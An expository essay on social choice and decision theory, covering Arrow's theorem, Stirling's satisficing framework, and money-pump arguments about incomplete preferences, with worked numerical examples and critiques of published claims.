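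The Marquis de Condorcet published this paradox in 1785. Three people can strictly rank three options in 216 combinations, and 12 of these produce a cycle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, this share grows with the number of voters and options, so cycles would be common in large electorates if every combination of rankings were equally likely. But even small systematic departures from that assumption can make cycles much rarer.

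### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other method could do better. He considered every rule that takes one total ordering from each member and returns a preference for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their modern form:

1. Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual total orderings. Three people ranking three options, with ties allowed, have 2,197 combinations.
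2. Social ordering: the result is always a total ordering.
3. Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, so does the group.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's preference between x and y depends only on how each member ranks x against y.
5. Non-dictatorship: there is no one whose strict preferences the group always shares, whatever the others want.

Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all five conditions if there are at least three options and a finite number of people. Majority voting fails only the second condition.

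A standard proof examines which sets of people are decisive, meaning that the group strictly prefers one option to another whenever everyone in the set does. The proof has three steps.

Step 1 shows that if a set of people S prevails on one pair of options when everyone else disagrees, it prevails on every pair, whatever the others think. Suppose the group prefers x to y whenever everyone in S does and everyone else prefers y to x. Now let the members of S rank x first, y second and z third, and let everyone else rank y above both x and z. The group prefers x to y by assumption, and y to z because everyone does, so by transitivity it prefers x to z. By independence, that preference can depend only on how people rank x against z, and we haven't specified how those outside S do. The group therefore prefers x to z whenever everyone in S does. Repeating the argument with other options shows that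 S is decisive.

Step 2 shows that any decisive set with more than one member contains a smaller one. Split the set into two parts, and suppose people have these rankings:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First part | x | y | z |
| Second part | y | z | x |
| Everyone else | z | x | y |

These are the three friends' rankings, with sets of people in place of the friends. Both parts prefer y to z, so the group does too. Because the group's ordering is complete, it either strictly prefers x to z or ranks z at least as high as x. If it prefers x to z, it agrees with the first part against everyone else, so the first part is decisive by Step 1. If it ranks z at least as high as x, then it prefers y to x by transitivity, because it prefers y to z. Only the second part prefers y to x, so the second part is decisive.

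Step 3 starts with the whole group, which is decisive by weak Pareto. Splitting it repeatedly must eventually leave a single decisive person, who is a dictator.

Step 2 relies on completeness, which leaves the group only two ways to compare x with z. Step 1 requires transitivity only for strict preferences, but Step 2 also requires it for combining a strict preference with a possible tie.

Many voting methods avoid the theorem by giving up independence. In the Borda count, for example, each voter gives the lowest option one point, the next lowest two, and so on. Suppose one voter ranks four candidates A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D. B wins with 11 points to A's 10. If the first voter now moves B from second place to last, B drops to 9 points and A wins, even though every voter still ranks A and B in the same order. The first voter therefore has a reason to lie about their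 ranking, an objection Borda reportedly answered by saying that he had designed his method for honest people.

### Why a group would need an ordering

The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow had applied a standard for individual choice to groups. If one person's preferences form a cycle, we may suspect that she is confused, but a cycle among the three friends shows only that they disagree.

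Arrow originally argued that a group's preferences must form an ordering to reflect rational choice. In the 1963 second edition of his book, he gave a different reason, that the result should not depend on how the group reaches it. In the friends' case, whoever decides the order of the votes can choose the holiday. If they first vote on the sea against the mountains, the sea wins and then loses to the city. If they begin with the mountains against the city, they end up at the sea. If they begin with the city against the sea, they go to the mountains.

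This argument is better because it doesn't treat the group as a person, but it supports a weaker requirement than Arrow's. Charles Plott showed in 1973 that a group with complete preferences can avoid depending on the route even if only its strict preferences are transitive. Its ties can be intransitive, like those of the coffee drinker who could not taste a single grain of sugar.

### Asking for less than a total ordering

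Suppose, then, that we keep completeness and Arrow's other conditions but require transitivity only for strict preferences. One rule that meets these conditions ranks x above y if everyone prefers x to y, and otherwise treats them as tied. No one is a dictator under this rule, but the friends' three destinations would all be tied. Amartya Sen showed in 1969 that the weaker requirement is compatible with Arrow's other conditions, but he noted that people would not generally find his own rule attractive.

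Allan Gibbard proved the same year that all such rules have a similar drawback. With at least three options, there is always an oligarchy, a set of people (only one, in a dictatorship) who get their way whenever they all agree. Each member also has a veto, so if a member strictly prefers x to y, the group never strictly prefers y to x.

The argument is close to Arrow's. Suppose Ana belongs to a decisive set that would stop being decisive if any member left, and that she prefers x to y but the group prefers y to x. Let z be a third option that Ana ranks between x and y, the rest of the set ranks above both, and everyone outside the set ranks below both. The whole set prefers z to y, so the group does too, and since the group prefers y to x, it must prefer z to x. But only the rest of the set prefers z to x, so by Step 1 they are decisive without Ana, which contradicts the assumption that the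 set is not decisive without her. If Ana were the set's only member, everyone would prefer x to z while the group preferred z to x, which weak Pareto forbids. Ana therefore has a veto, and so does every other member of the set.

This argument does not assume completeness, so it also applies to groups with partial orderings. Leaving x and y uncompared instead of tied removes the dictator but not the oligarchs, each of whom can stop the group from ranking against her. In the most equal version, everyone is an oligarch, so the group ranks a pair of options only when its members are unanimous.

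Casanova, Miranda and Zaffalon, in *Joint desirability foundations of social choice and opinion pooling*, reach similar results in a more general setting, where each person supplies a set of gambles she would accept and may have no view about others. They conclude that incompleteness is "necessary for democracy", by which they mean a rule that adopts only the opinions everyone shares. Such a rule is very cautious. If people ranked options at random, three people would agree on a quarter of all pairs, and ten people on about one pair in 500. Real groups usually agree more than that, but larger groups are still likely to agree on fewer pairs.

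Even so, a gap in the ranking often describes a divided group better than a tie. Maynard-Reid and Lehmann, in *Representing and Aggregating Conflicting Beliefs*, compare a group whose members are all indifferent between two films with one whose members disagree about them. If a passer-by recommends one of the films, the first group may as well follow the advice, but the second should hesitate. A total ordering has to record both cases as ties. Their proposal lets a group have reasons on both sides of a comparison. But it treats all options linked by a cycle of such reasons as in conflict, even if everyone ranks two of them the same way, so it loses some of the agreement that the unanimity rule keeps.

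The weakest of the usual requirements is that the group's strict preferences be acyclic. This ensures that every finite menu has at least one unbeaten option, and some groups can satisfy it without giving anyone a veto. Suppose ten people are choosing among three options, and the group prefers one option to another only if at least seven of them do. If the group's preferences formed a cycle, at most three people would disagree with each of its three preferences, or nine in all, so at least one person would agree with the entire cycle. This can't happen, because nobody's own preferences are cyclic. Nobody has a veto, because any seven people can outvote the other three.

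This stops working when there are at least as many options as people. Suppose the rule treats all options alike, satisfies independence, and never ranks an option lower because someone has come to like it more. If nobody has a veto, the others can together overrule any one person. With *n* people and *n* options, we can give each person the same ranking but start it one place further along, as with the three friends. Only one person then opposes each step round the circle, so the group's preferences form a cycle. To avoid this, someone must have a veto. Three yes/no choices already give eight possible menus, so if a household of eight or fewer uses such a rule to choose a common dinner, it can avoid cycles only by giving someone a veto.

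Larger groups may also have to give someone a veto. Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein proved in 1972 that this happens with at least four people and at least three options if the rule is acyclic, meets Arrow's conditions on domain, unanimity and independence, and always lets one person's change of mind break a tie. The seven-vote rule avoids this only because it counts both 5–5 and 6–4 splits as ties.

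Individual rights can cause cycles too. In Sen's example, two men called Lewd and Prude must decide which of them, if either, will read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd's first choice is that Prude reads it, his second is that he reads it himself, and his last is that nobody does. Prude's first choice is that nobody reads it, his second is that he reads it himself, and his last is that Lewd does. If each man may decide whether he reads it himself, Lewd's preference ranks Lewd reading it above nobody reading it, and Prude's ranks nobody reading it above Prude reading it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, which completes a cycle. Sen proved that no rule for all possible preferences can respect unanimity, give at least two people a decisive say over one pair of options each, and always avoid cycles.

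A more hopeful approach is to drop the requirement that the rule handle every combination of rankings. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting among an odd number of people produces an ordering if their preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options can be arranged along a line so that each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three bears sharing a pot of porridge. Papa Bear likes it as hot as possible, Mama Bear as cold as possible, and Baby Bear likes it warm, or failing that hot. The majority prefers warm to hot and hot to cold.

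Experiments that recorded people's preferences before and after they discussed an issue are consistent with discussion making preferences more single-peaked, though the evidence is still limited. If people do influence each other in this way, that may help a group reach a ranking by changing what its members want, and they could then vote in the ordinary way without multiplying anything.

### Conditional preferences without numbers

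Stirling accepts Arrow's theorem but thinks it applies to a different problem. *Satisficing* (Stirling, 2011) describes optimisation as a concept for individuals, because to optimise, a group must act as if it were a single entity, and its members' orderings do not in general give it an ordering to act on. His later chapter, *Aggregation* (2016), contrasts classical social choice, which combines unconditional orderings to prescribe a choice, with his own approach, which aims to model the relationships that form as conditional preferences spread through a society and to derive a choice from that model.

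Group members in Arrow's framework rank the options unconditionally, without indicating how strong their preferences are. In Stirling's, they express conditional preferences as numbers. Either change might explain why Stirling always gets a ranking, so we should consider them separately.

Suppose first that members can state conditional preferences only as rankings, so each person gives one ordering for each way the people who influence her might feel. In some groups nobody influences anyone, and each member gives the same ordering every time. A rule for all conditional preferences must cover these groups, and for them it is a rule of the kind Arrow studied. If it satisfies all his conditions except non-dictatorship, it has a dictator there. Allowing conditional preferences therefore doesn't avoid Arrow's result, because it only adds cases that the rule must handle.

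Stirling could reply that his theory is meant for groups whose members do influence each other. But Stirling and Felin present ordinary, unconditional utilities as a special case of their framework, and the chain rule gives a joint ranking for that case too, so conditionality cannot be the reason the rule succeeds.

Restricting the theory to groups with strong influence would also change what Arrow's conditions mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a committee of three that votes by majority. One member, Zelig, has no opinions of his own and always copies whoever sits closest to him. Whatever Zelig prefers, his neighbour prefers too, so it wins by at least two votes to one. He meets Arrow's definition of a dictator, although he is the least powerful person in the room. Where some members always follow others, we may have good reason to drop the non-dictatorship condition,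 but that reason has nothing to do with how we combine their preferences.

### Numbers and comparisons between people

Now suppose the members supply numbers but no conditional preferences. Sen extended Arrow's framework to this case by letting each person give every option a utility, which measures the strength of her preferences on her own scale. We can then say, for example, that she gains twice as much from one change as from another. Sen assumed at first that we cannot compare one person's scale with another's, so we can multiply anyone's utilities by a positive number, or add a constant to them, without losing any information. He proved that Arrow's result still holds under this assumption.

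By independence, the group's ranking of x and y can depend only on the utilities people give to x and y. Suppose Ana gives them 0.9 and 0.1. We can turn these numbers into 0.51 and 0.49, or any other two numbers in the same order, by choosing a different unit and zero point. We can do the same separately for everyone else. For any one pair of options, the numbers therefore contain no more information than the rankings, so Arrow's theorem still applies.

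To escape it, we need some way to compare people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three kinds of comparison, any one of which is enough:

- If we can compare how well off different people are, we can rank options by the position of the worst-off person.
- If we can compare gains and losses, we can add up everyone's utilities, as utilitarians do.
- If zero marks a meaningful level for everyone, such as a poverty line, we can count how many people fall below it, with one person's preferences breaking ties.

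Stirling's method is closest to the last of these. When nobody influences anyone else, the joint value of everyone favouring the same outcome is the product of their scores for it. If all scores are positive, ranking outcomes by this product satisfies weak Pareto, independence and non-dictatorship. Multiplying all of Ana's scores by ten makes every product ten times larger, so the ranking stays the same. But adding a constant to her scores can change the ranking, even though her preferences haven't changed. The ranking therefore depends on her zero point, which Sen's assumption treats as arbitrary. The product also determines how much one person's gain offsets another's loss. If Ana's score for an outcome doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, that exactly offsets a fall in Ben's from 0.8 to 0.4.

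Scaling each person's scores to sum to one doesn't solve this, because it fixes the unit but not the zero. We could also fix the zero, for example by giving each person's worst outcome a score of zero. But Ana's scores for x and y would then depend on how bad she thinks the worst outcome is, so a change in her opinion of z could reverse the group's ranking of x and y. This would violate independence, as the Borda count does.

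The same point holds without numbers. Suppose voters grade each option from "excellent" to "terrible", and we rank the options by their median grades. This method satisfies versions of all Arrow's conditions. But voters must mean the same thing by "excellent". If their standards might differ widely, an impossibility theorem closely related to Arrow's applies.

*Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi, 2021) considers how preferences should combine when groups merge. If two committees both prefer x to y, the merged committee should too. If one prefers x and the other is indifferent, the merged committee should prefer x. For rankings that come from linear scores, the paper proves that, under some technical conditions, a method meets both requirements only if it averages people's scores, giving each person a fixed weight that doesn't depend on which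 committee she sits on. Without the second requirement, a method may also rank people by importance and ignore everyone below the top rank. Either way, the method has to specify how much one person counts relative to another. Multiplying the scores of people who don't influence each other is a case of weighted averaging, since it amounts to adding the logarithms of their scores with equal weights.

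Stirling avoids Arrow's conclusion by comparing utilities between people, not by making preferences conditional. Archibald and colleagues openly endorsed such comparisons, but Stirling and Felin appeal to a freedom to rescale utilities that would rule them out.

### What conditionality adds

Conditional preferences still affect which ranking the group gets. The flatmates planning a party ended up with individual scores of 0.6 for Friday and 0.4 for Saturday, and 0.37 for cooking and 0.63 for a delivery. Suppose two other flatmates have exactly these scores but don't influence each other. Multiplying gives a different ranking:

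| Party | With influence | Without influence |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, delivery | 0.27 | 0.378 |
| Saturday, delivery | 0.36 | 0.252 |
| Friday, cooking | 0.33 | 0.222 |
| Saturday, cooking | 0.04 | 0.148 |

The first pair should have a delivery on Saturday and the second on Friday, although both pairs have the same final individual preferences. No rule based only on those preferences could distinguish them. This is a real difference from Arrow's framework, and it supports Stirling's claim that unconditional rankings leave out something about the group.

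It is less clear that the extra information always improves the group ranking. Suppose two colleagues can each join a shared project or work alone. Each gives 0.4 to both joining, nothing to joining by herself, and 0.3 to each of the two outcomes in which she works alone. Neither influences the other. To calculate Stirling's group utility, we add up each colleague's scores for her own action, which gives 0.4 for joining and 0.6 for working alone, and then multiply:

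| Outcome | First colleague's score | Second colleague's score | Group utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work alone | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Only the first joins | 0 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Only the second joins | 0.3 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Both join | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |

Both colleagues like the shared project best, but the group utility ranks it last. This violates weak Pareto, which even most critics of Arrow accept. The summing causes the problem, since ranking outcomes by the product of the colleagues' scores for the whole outcome would put the shared project first, with 0.16 against 0.09 for working alone. Stirling and Felin might answer that their group utility is meant for people who influence each other. But if each colleague's preferences were very slightly sensitive to the other's, the numbers would barely change and the shared project would still come last.

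### Whether a group can prefer anything

Stirling and Felin reply that Shubik's warning about group preferences is much weaker once members care about each other's preferences, because people who look beyond themselves will also consider the group's interests.

That may be true of the members, but each of them still has this concern for the group individually. If the two colleagues both want to work together and a calculation ranks working together last, it would be strange to say that the group prefers to work apart. Stirling and Felin could more plausibly claim that a group has a preference when its members recognise the group ranking as a fair account of what they want together.

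Buchanan went further than Shubik and saw cycles as a possible advantage of majority rule. If today's majority can lose to a different one tomorrow, no group of people is permanently in charge. From this point of view, we shouldn't regret that the group lacks a complete ranking. But the friends still need to book a holiday, and Buchanan's argument doesn't help them choose a fair order in which to vote.

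A group ranking can also be useful without being anyone's desire. Sen distinguished voting rules from the judgements of a planner who wants to know which policy would be best for a society. Such a planner may be entitled to compare how much different people would gain, even if such comparisons are not legitimate in a voting rule, and the resulting ranking is her judgement about the group. An engineer designing a team of robots by Stirling's method is in much the same position. She can decide how to weigh one robot's scores against another's, and the joint ranking then represents what she wants the team to do.

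## The view that good choices do not need a complete ranking

The three friends have to book a holiday even if no one can rank their destinations. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) argues that people may have to choose before they have finished judging the options, which he calls "decisional inescapability". Some economists and philosophers therefore reject the demand for a complete ranking and ask how people can choose sensibly without one.

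### Optimal and maximal options

An option is optimal if it is at least as good as everything else on the menu, and maximal if nothing else on the menu is better. For an agent who can compare every pair, the optimal and maximal options are the same, because an option that isn't worse than another must be at least as good. They can differ if she leaves some pairs uncompared.

*Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (Gustafsson 2016) discusses how a career as a clarinettist compares with one in law. It seems reasonable not to judge either career at least as good as the other. Suppose a clarinettist with a law degree has three offers: an orchestra post, the same post for £100 a year less, and a job in a law firm. She prefers the first to the second but can't compare the law job with either.

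| Offer | At least as good as both others? | Is another offer better? |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestra, full pay | no | no |
| Orchestra, £100 less | no | yes |
| Law firm | no | no |

None of the offers is optimal, but two are maximal. Her preferences rule out the lower-paid orchestra post and leave her free to take either of the others.

An option is maximal if the agent strictly prefers no other option on the menu to it. A finite menu always has at least one maximal option if her strict preferences contain no cycle. If her preferences form a partial ordering, an option is maximal exactly when it ranks first, perhaps in a tie, in some completion of that ordering, meaning a complete ranking that preserves her existing preferences. She can therefore choose a maximal option without having to say which completion is hers.

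Making a good choice takes much less information than a complete ranking. Someone who prefers one of five objects to each of the others has made only four of the ten possible comparisons, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that she needn't rank the other four objects. But the fewer comparisons she makes, the fewer options maximality rules out, and if she can't compare any of them, every option is maximal.

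### Utility functions for incomplete preferences

Maximal choice is compatible with much of the usual mathematics. The standard theory of expected utility, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, assumes a complete ranking of lotteries. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a parallel theory without this assumption. He doubted that completeness describes people accurately, or even that it is a reasonable demand on them.

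In Aumann's theory, if the agent prefers one lottery to another, the preferred lottery has a higher expected utility, and if she is indifferent between them, their expected utilities are equal. The converse doesn't hold, since one lottery may have a higher expected utility than another even though she can't compare them. For the clarinettist, we could give the orchestra post a utility of 2 and the lower-paid version 1. The law job could have any utility, such as 0, 1.5 or 3. Maximising utility then selects the orchestra post or the law job, depending on the number we chose, but never the lower-paid post. Any option that maximises such a function is maximal for her, because an option she preferred to it would have a higher utility.

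One of Aumann's theorems was false as he first stated it. His 1964 correction shows that it holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preference, or if we strengthen one of the other assumptions.

A single utility function would give the law job a definite place in the clarinettist's ranking, though she never gave it one. In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001) instead represent preferences like hers by a set of utility functions. One lottery is at least as good as another if every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. They prove that, under a technical condition on the prizes, such a set exists and is essentially unique whenever the preferences satisfy the standard axioms apart from completeness. For the clarinettist, one function could put the law job first and another could put it last, provided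 that both rank the full-pay orchestra post above the lower-paid one.

### Choosing before a conflict is resolved

Aumann leaves open how the clarinettist should choose between two maximal options. The philosopher Isaac Levi allows her to use further tests, and denies that her choice must then show what she prefers. In *Conflict and Social Agency*, Levi (1982) says that most decision theorists and moralists think a rational agent resolves every conflict among her values before she chooses or by choosing. He disagrees, and uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a son torn between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. The son has to do one or the other, but he needn't think that his decision was for the best, all things considered.

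Levi applies this to the Allais gambles, in which many people choose A over B and D over C. A has a higher expected utility than B only if the step from nothing to $1 million is worth more than ten times the step from $1 million to $5 million. The same condition must hold for C to have a higher expected utility than D.

Levi imagines a Mr Unsurething, who is sure that going from nothing to $1 million is worth more than going from $1 million to $5 million, but not whether it is worth ten times as much. Expected utility therefore can't settle his choice in either pair, so he uses a second test and compares the worst outcomes. The worst outcome is $1 million under A and nothing under B, so he chooses A. It is nothing under both C and D, so he compares the next-worst outcomes, which are $1 million and $5 million, and chooses D. He hasn't violated the sure-thing principle, because the principle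 concerns preferences, and he doesn't prefer A to B or D to C.

This explanation can at least be tested. If 50 tickets carried the $5 million prize instead of ten, the first step would have to be worth 50 times the second for A to be the better choice. Someone who rules out a ratio that high should choose B and D. If people still chose A, Levi's explanation would look less plausible than one based on a special liking for certainty.

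Levi is willing to treat groups as agents and thinks the same standards apply to them. He reads Arrow's other conditions as preventing a society from resolving conflicts between its members' interests, while the demand for a social ordering requires it to resolve them all. A society avoids this contradiction if it may make decisions while its conflicts remain unresolved. Levi accepts leaving some conflicts unresolved, but he still finds the other conditions troubling because they rule out resolving any. He isn't convinced that we must always avoid comparing one person's gains with another's.

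A second test won't always help a group either. The three friends don't unanimously prefer any destination to another. Avoiding last choices wouldn't narrow the options, because each destination is last for one of them. They could reasonably draw lots, and on Levi's view they wouldn't have to claim that the winning destination was the best.

### Good enough

Stirling and his co-authors think that maximality is too weak a requirement in one respect. In their view, we can rationally choose an option only if we know of nothing better and also know that it is good enough.

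In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon introduced satisficing, the best-known account of choosing an option that is "good enough". The agent sets an aspiration level and stops searching when she finds an option that meets it. Someone looking for a flat might take the first one that costs under £1,000 a month and is within half an hour of work. She doesn't have to rank the flats she has seen, let alone those she hasn't.

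Stirling, Goodrich and Packard (2002) object in *Satisficing Equilibria* that aspiration levels are arbitrary. If the flat-hunter sets hers too low, she gives up a better flat for no reason, and if she sets it too high, no flat will qualify. To choose a sensible level, she would need to know roughly how good the best available flat is, which would require the search she wanted to avoid. In a group, what satisfies one member may also depend on what satisfies another.

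Their alternative compares the benefits and costs of each option. An option's selectability, p_S, measures how well it serves the agent's goals, and its rejectability, p_R, measures how much it uses up in money, energy or safety. Both functions are non-negative, and each sums to one over all the options. The agent keeps option u if

p_S(u) ≥ q × p_R(u)

where q sets how strict the test is. Stirling and Moon adapted it from Levi's work on belief, in which an inquirer keeps a hypothesis if it is probable enough compared with the value of the information gained by rejecting it.

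Suppose a delivery robot has three possible routes:

| Route | Selectability | Rejectability | Highest q at which it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.83 |
| Ring road | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Back lanes | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

With q at 1, the robot keeps the ring road and the back lanes. It rejects the motorway, which serves its goals best but costs too much. Stirling and colleagues then add a second condition, which removes any option if another offers more benefit at no greater cost, or at least as much benefit at a lower cost. This removes the back lanes.

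If q is at most 1, at least one option always passes the main test. If every option failed, p_S(u) would be less than q × p_R(u) for each option u. Since p_S and p_R each sum to 1 over all the options, adding these inequalities would give 1 < q. If q is greater than 1, every option may fail. In the example, all three routes fail when q is 1.6.

The scaling provides this guarantee, but it is also a weakness. If the cost of every route doubled, the scaled costs would stay the same and the same routes would pass, even though the robot should perhaps now stay at home. Simon's fixed threshold can reject every option.

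Stirling and Moon also call their test intrinsic, meaning that it judges an option only by its own qualities. But because the costs are scaled to sum to one, the result for one option also depends on the others. Suppose we add a fourth route, a flooded road that is useless and costs as much as the other three together. Rescaling the costs halves the rejectability of the original three routes. The motorway now passes easily, with 0.5 against a rejectability of 0.3, although nothing about the motorway has changed.

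### The negotiation theorem

For a group, Stirling and Moon define selectability and rejectability over combinations that contain one option for each member. A combination is jointly satisficing if it passes the test with these joint functions. A member's option is individually satisficing if it passes the test with that member's marginal selectability and rejectability.

Stirling and colleagues give a small numerical example, which we can illustrate with two neighbours planning a street stall. The first chooses the day, Saturday or Sunday, and the second chooses what to sell, cakes or plants.

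| Combination | Joint selectability | Joint rejectability | Passes with q = 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday, cakes | 0.28 | 0.30 | no |
| Saturday, plants | 0.40 | 0.30 | yes |
| Sunday, cakes | 0.30 | 0.20 | yes |
| Sunday, plants | 0.02 | 0.20 | no |

For the first neighbour, Saturday passes with marginals of 0.68 against 0.60, and Sunday fails with 0.32 against 0.40. For the second neighbour, cakes pass with 0.58 against 0.50, and plants fail with 0.42 against 0.50.

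The negotiation theorem states that any individually satisficing option belongs to at least one jointly satisficing combination. To prove it, suppose that Saturday is individually satisficing for the first neighbour but belongs to no jointly satisficing combination. Then in every combination with Saturday, selectability is less than q times rejectability. Adding up the selectabilities and rejectabilities of these combinations shows that her own selectability for Saturday is also less than q times its rejectability. Saturday is therefore not individually satisficing for her, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works for any member of a group of any size.

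Stirling and Moon conclude that everyone has a place in the negotiation, but the theorem doesn't guarantee an agreement that suits everyone at once. The first neighbour accepts only Saturday and the second accepts only cakes, yet a cake stall on Saturday fails the joint test. Saturday is jointly acceptable only with plants, which the second neighbour rejects.

The neighbours can lower their standards by reducing q. At 0.933, a cake stall on Saturday just passes. Stirling and colleagues treat the size of the reduction as a measure of how much compromise the group needs. Some value of q will always produce an agreement, but only because everything passes when q is 0. If a member refuses to go low enough, the negotiation fails.

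Stirling and colleagues also state that if the members are independent of one another, the jointly satisficing combinations are exactly those in which every member's option is individually satisficing. This isn't quite right, because one member's strong scores can make up for another's weak ones. Suppose one member's option has a selectability of 0.9 and a rejectability of 0.3, and another's has 0.4 and 0.6. With q at 1, the second option fails individually. But scores multiply for independent members, so the combination has a selectability of 0.36 and a rejectability of 0.18, and it passes.

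Stirling's version of satisficing still relies on complete rankings, unlike Simon's, in which a flat-hunter can choose without one. Its two functions, selectability and rejectability, each assign a number to every combination. Stirling and Moon state that this produces a total ordering of selectability and another of rejectability, for the community and for each member. They build these orderings from local ones by the chain rule. They depart from the standard theory by dropping the requirement that each agent do the best it can for itself.

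### The money pump against cycles

The strongest argument for completeness is that an agent with incomplete preferences can lose money through a series of trades, each of which she finds acceptable. Philosophers call such a series a money pump, and they first used it to argue against cyclic preferences.

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a university dean in 1955 who has three contracts for a new recruit: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The recruit prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case he would give up $500 for more prestige. But he prefers C to A, because a $1,000 difference in salary matters more to him than the prestige. He starts with A and pays the dean $20 to exchange it for C, another $20 to exchange C for B, and another $20 to exchange B for A. He ends up with the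 contract he started with and $60 less.

A recruit who knew what was coming could avoid this. He would see that if he took B, he would go on to pay for A, so he would stop at C. Gustafsson therefore describes a version that works even on someone who knows every offer in advance. The dean makes up to three offers and stops as soon as the recruit accepts one:

1. Pay $20 and keep A.
2. Exchange A for B.
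3. Exchange A for C.

If the recruit refuses all three offers, he keeps A for nothing. But he knows he would accept the third, since he prefers C to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and he would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A minus $20. He pays the $20 as long as he prefers A to B by more than that amount.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, such arguments assume that the agent can trade money against the things she has preferences about, and that she would always pay some sum for a preferred exchange, however much she has already paid. Gustafsson adds that it doesn't matter how unlikely anyone is to meet such a dean, because whether preferences are rational shouldn't depend on luck.

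### The money pump against gaps

The clarinettist may still lose money, even though her preferences contain no cycle. Suppose she holds the orchestra post at full pay. Someone offers to exchange it for the law job, and then to exchange the law job for the orchestra post at £100 less. Each time, she doesn't prefer the job she has to the one offered, so she may accept both exchanges. She then has the job she started with, but is paid £100 less.

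This couldn't happen if she were indifferent between the orchestra post and the law job, because any pay cut would then break the tie and she would refuse the second exchange. But if there is a gap in her preferences, a small change to one option may not give her a reason to choose it. Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* gives the example of someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and who may still be unable to choose when a dollar is added to the egg.

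The argument so far is weak, because nothing forces the clarinettist to make both exchanges. She could refuse either without going against her preferences. Gustafsson accepts this and constructs a series that does force her, given one further principle: she shouldn't pass up an option if doing so might leave her with a worse version of it and can't lead to anything she prefers. She again holds the orchestra post at full pay, and the offers stop when she accepts one:

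1. The orchestra post at £100 less.
2. The orchestra post at £200 less.
3. The law job.
4. The law job at £100 less.

At the fourth offer, she can't compare the lower-paid law job with the full-pay orchestra post, so she might take either. If she refuses the third offer, she therefore risks getting a worse version of the law job and can't get anything she prefers to the law job itself, so she would accept the law job at the third offer. At the second offer, she can't compare the law job with the orchestra post at £200 less, so she might take either. If she refuses the first offer, she therefore risks losing £200 instead of £100, and again can't get anything she prefers. She accepts the first offer and loses £100, although she could have refused every offer and kept her full pay.

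### Remembering what one has turned down

Thornley replies that the clarinettist needs only a simple policy of never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. At the fourth offer, she has turned down the law job at full pay, so she won't take it at £100 less. She can therefore safely refuse the third offer. At the second, she has turned down the £100 cut, so she won't accept a £200 cut. If she refuses the first offer, she will end up with either the orchestra post or the law job, both at full pay. Neither is worse than the orchestra post at £100 less, and one is better, so she has no reason to accept the cut.

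Thornley also argues that the policy never requires her to act against a preference if her strict preferences are transitive and she knows what offers are coming. Suppose she turned down X and now faces Y and Z. The policy could require her to act against a preference only if Y were worse than X and Z were worse than Y. By transitivity, Z would then also be worse than X. With foresight, she wouldn't have turned down X, because both remaining options would be worse.

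Gustafsson assumes that only the options still open should guide a choice. Once the clarinettist has given up the orchestra post at full pay, he regards it as a sunk cost, which gives her no reason to refuse the same post at lower pay later. This is a good principle for someone who would otherwise ignore her preferences because of past choices, but it is less convincing when her preferences don't settle the matter. She could flip a coin to choose between two options she can't compare, so it is hard to see why she may not choose based on what she has already given up.

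Gustafsson argues that rationality requires complete preferences, whereas Thornley asks whether advanced artificial agents will have them. Thornley needs to show only that such agents could safely do without them, and a workable policy is enough to show that.

If the clarinettist accepted only exchanges for something she strictly preferred, she would avoid these losses, but she would also refuse the law job even when she knew she could then exchange it for a better-paid orchestra post. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen distinguishes agents whose preferences can't force them into a sure loss from agents that also never pass up a sure gain. He proposes a rule meant to give agents with incomplete preferences both properties, and hopes it could help in designing AI systems that remain willing to shut down.

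A critic in the discussion of Petersen's rule objected that once an agent settles on a plan, it behaves as though its preferences were complete. Petersen answered that one sequence of choices doesn't reveal a complete ranking. The clarinettist might take the law job this year but the orchestra post if she faced the same offers again, so she doesn't strictly prefer the law job. She isn't indifferent either, because a small rise in the orchestra's pay wouldn't settle her choice. This seems right about her preferences, but the critic's objection was about how an agent behaves after adopting a plan, and for that it may matter little that the agent could have adopted another.

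Gustafsson also thinks completeness is less demanding than it sounds. A calculator stores a method for adding numbers, not the sum of every pair, and an agent likewise needs only a disposition to rank any two options if she compares them. This answers the worry that nobody could hold trillions of comparisons in mind. It doesn't resolve the clarinettist's case, because she has compared the two careers and still can't rank them.

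Thornley's policy would also save the dean's recruit his $20, but only by making him act against one of his own preferences. By the third offer, he has turned down B, and C is worse than B, so under the policy he must keep A, even though he prefers C to A. Knowing that he will keep A, he can refuse all three offers and pay nothing.

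## Whether the local orderings fix the result or the numbers do

Gustafsson and Thornley disagree about whether an agent needs a complete ranking. Stirling's chain rule always produces one, so the question for his theory is where that ranking comes from. Stirling and Moon describe it as emerging from local orderings. The two flatmates planning a party have three such orderings. Agent 1 prefers Friday to Saturday, and agent 2 would rather cook if agent 1 wants Friday and order a delivery if agent 1 wants Saturday. We can test the claim by keeping all three orderings and changing only the scores. The flatmates and the calculations are illustrations and do not come from Stirling's papers.

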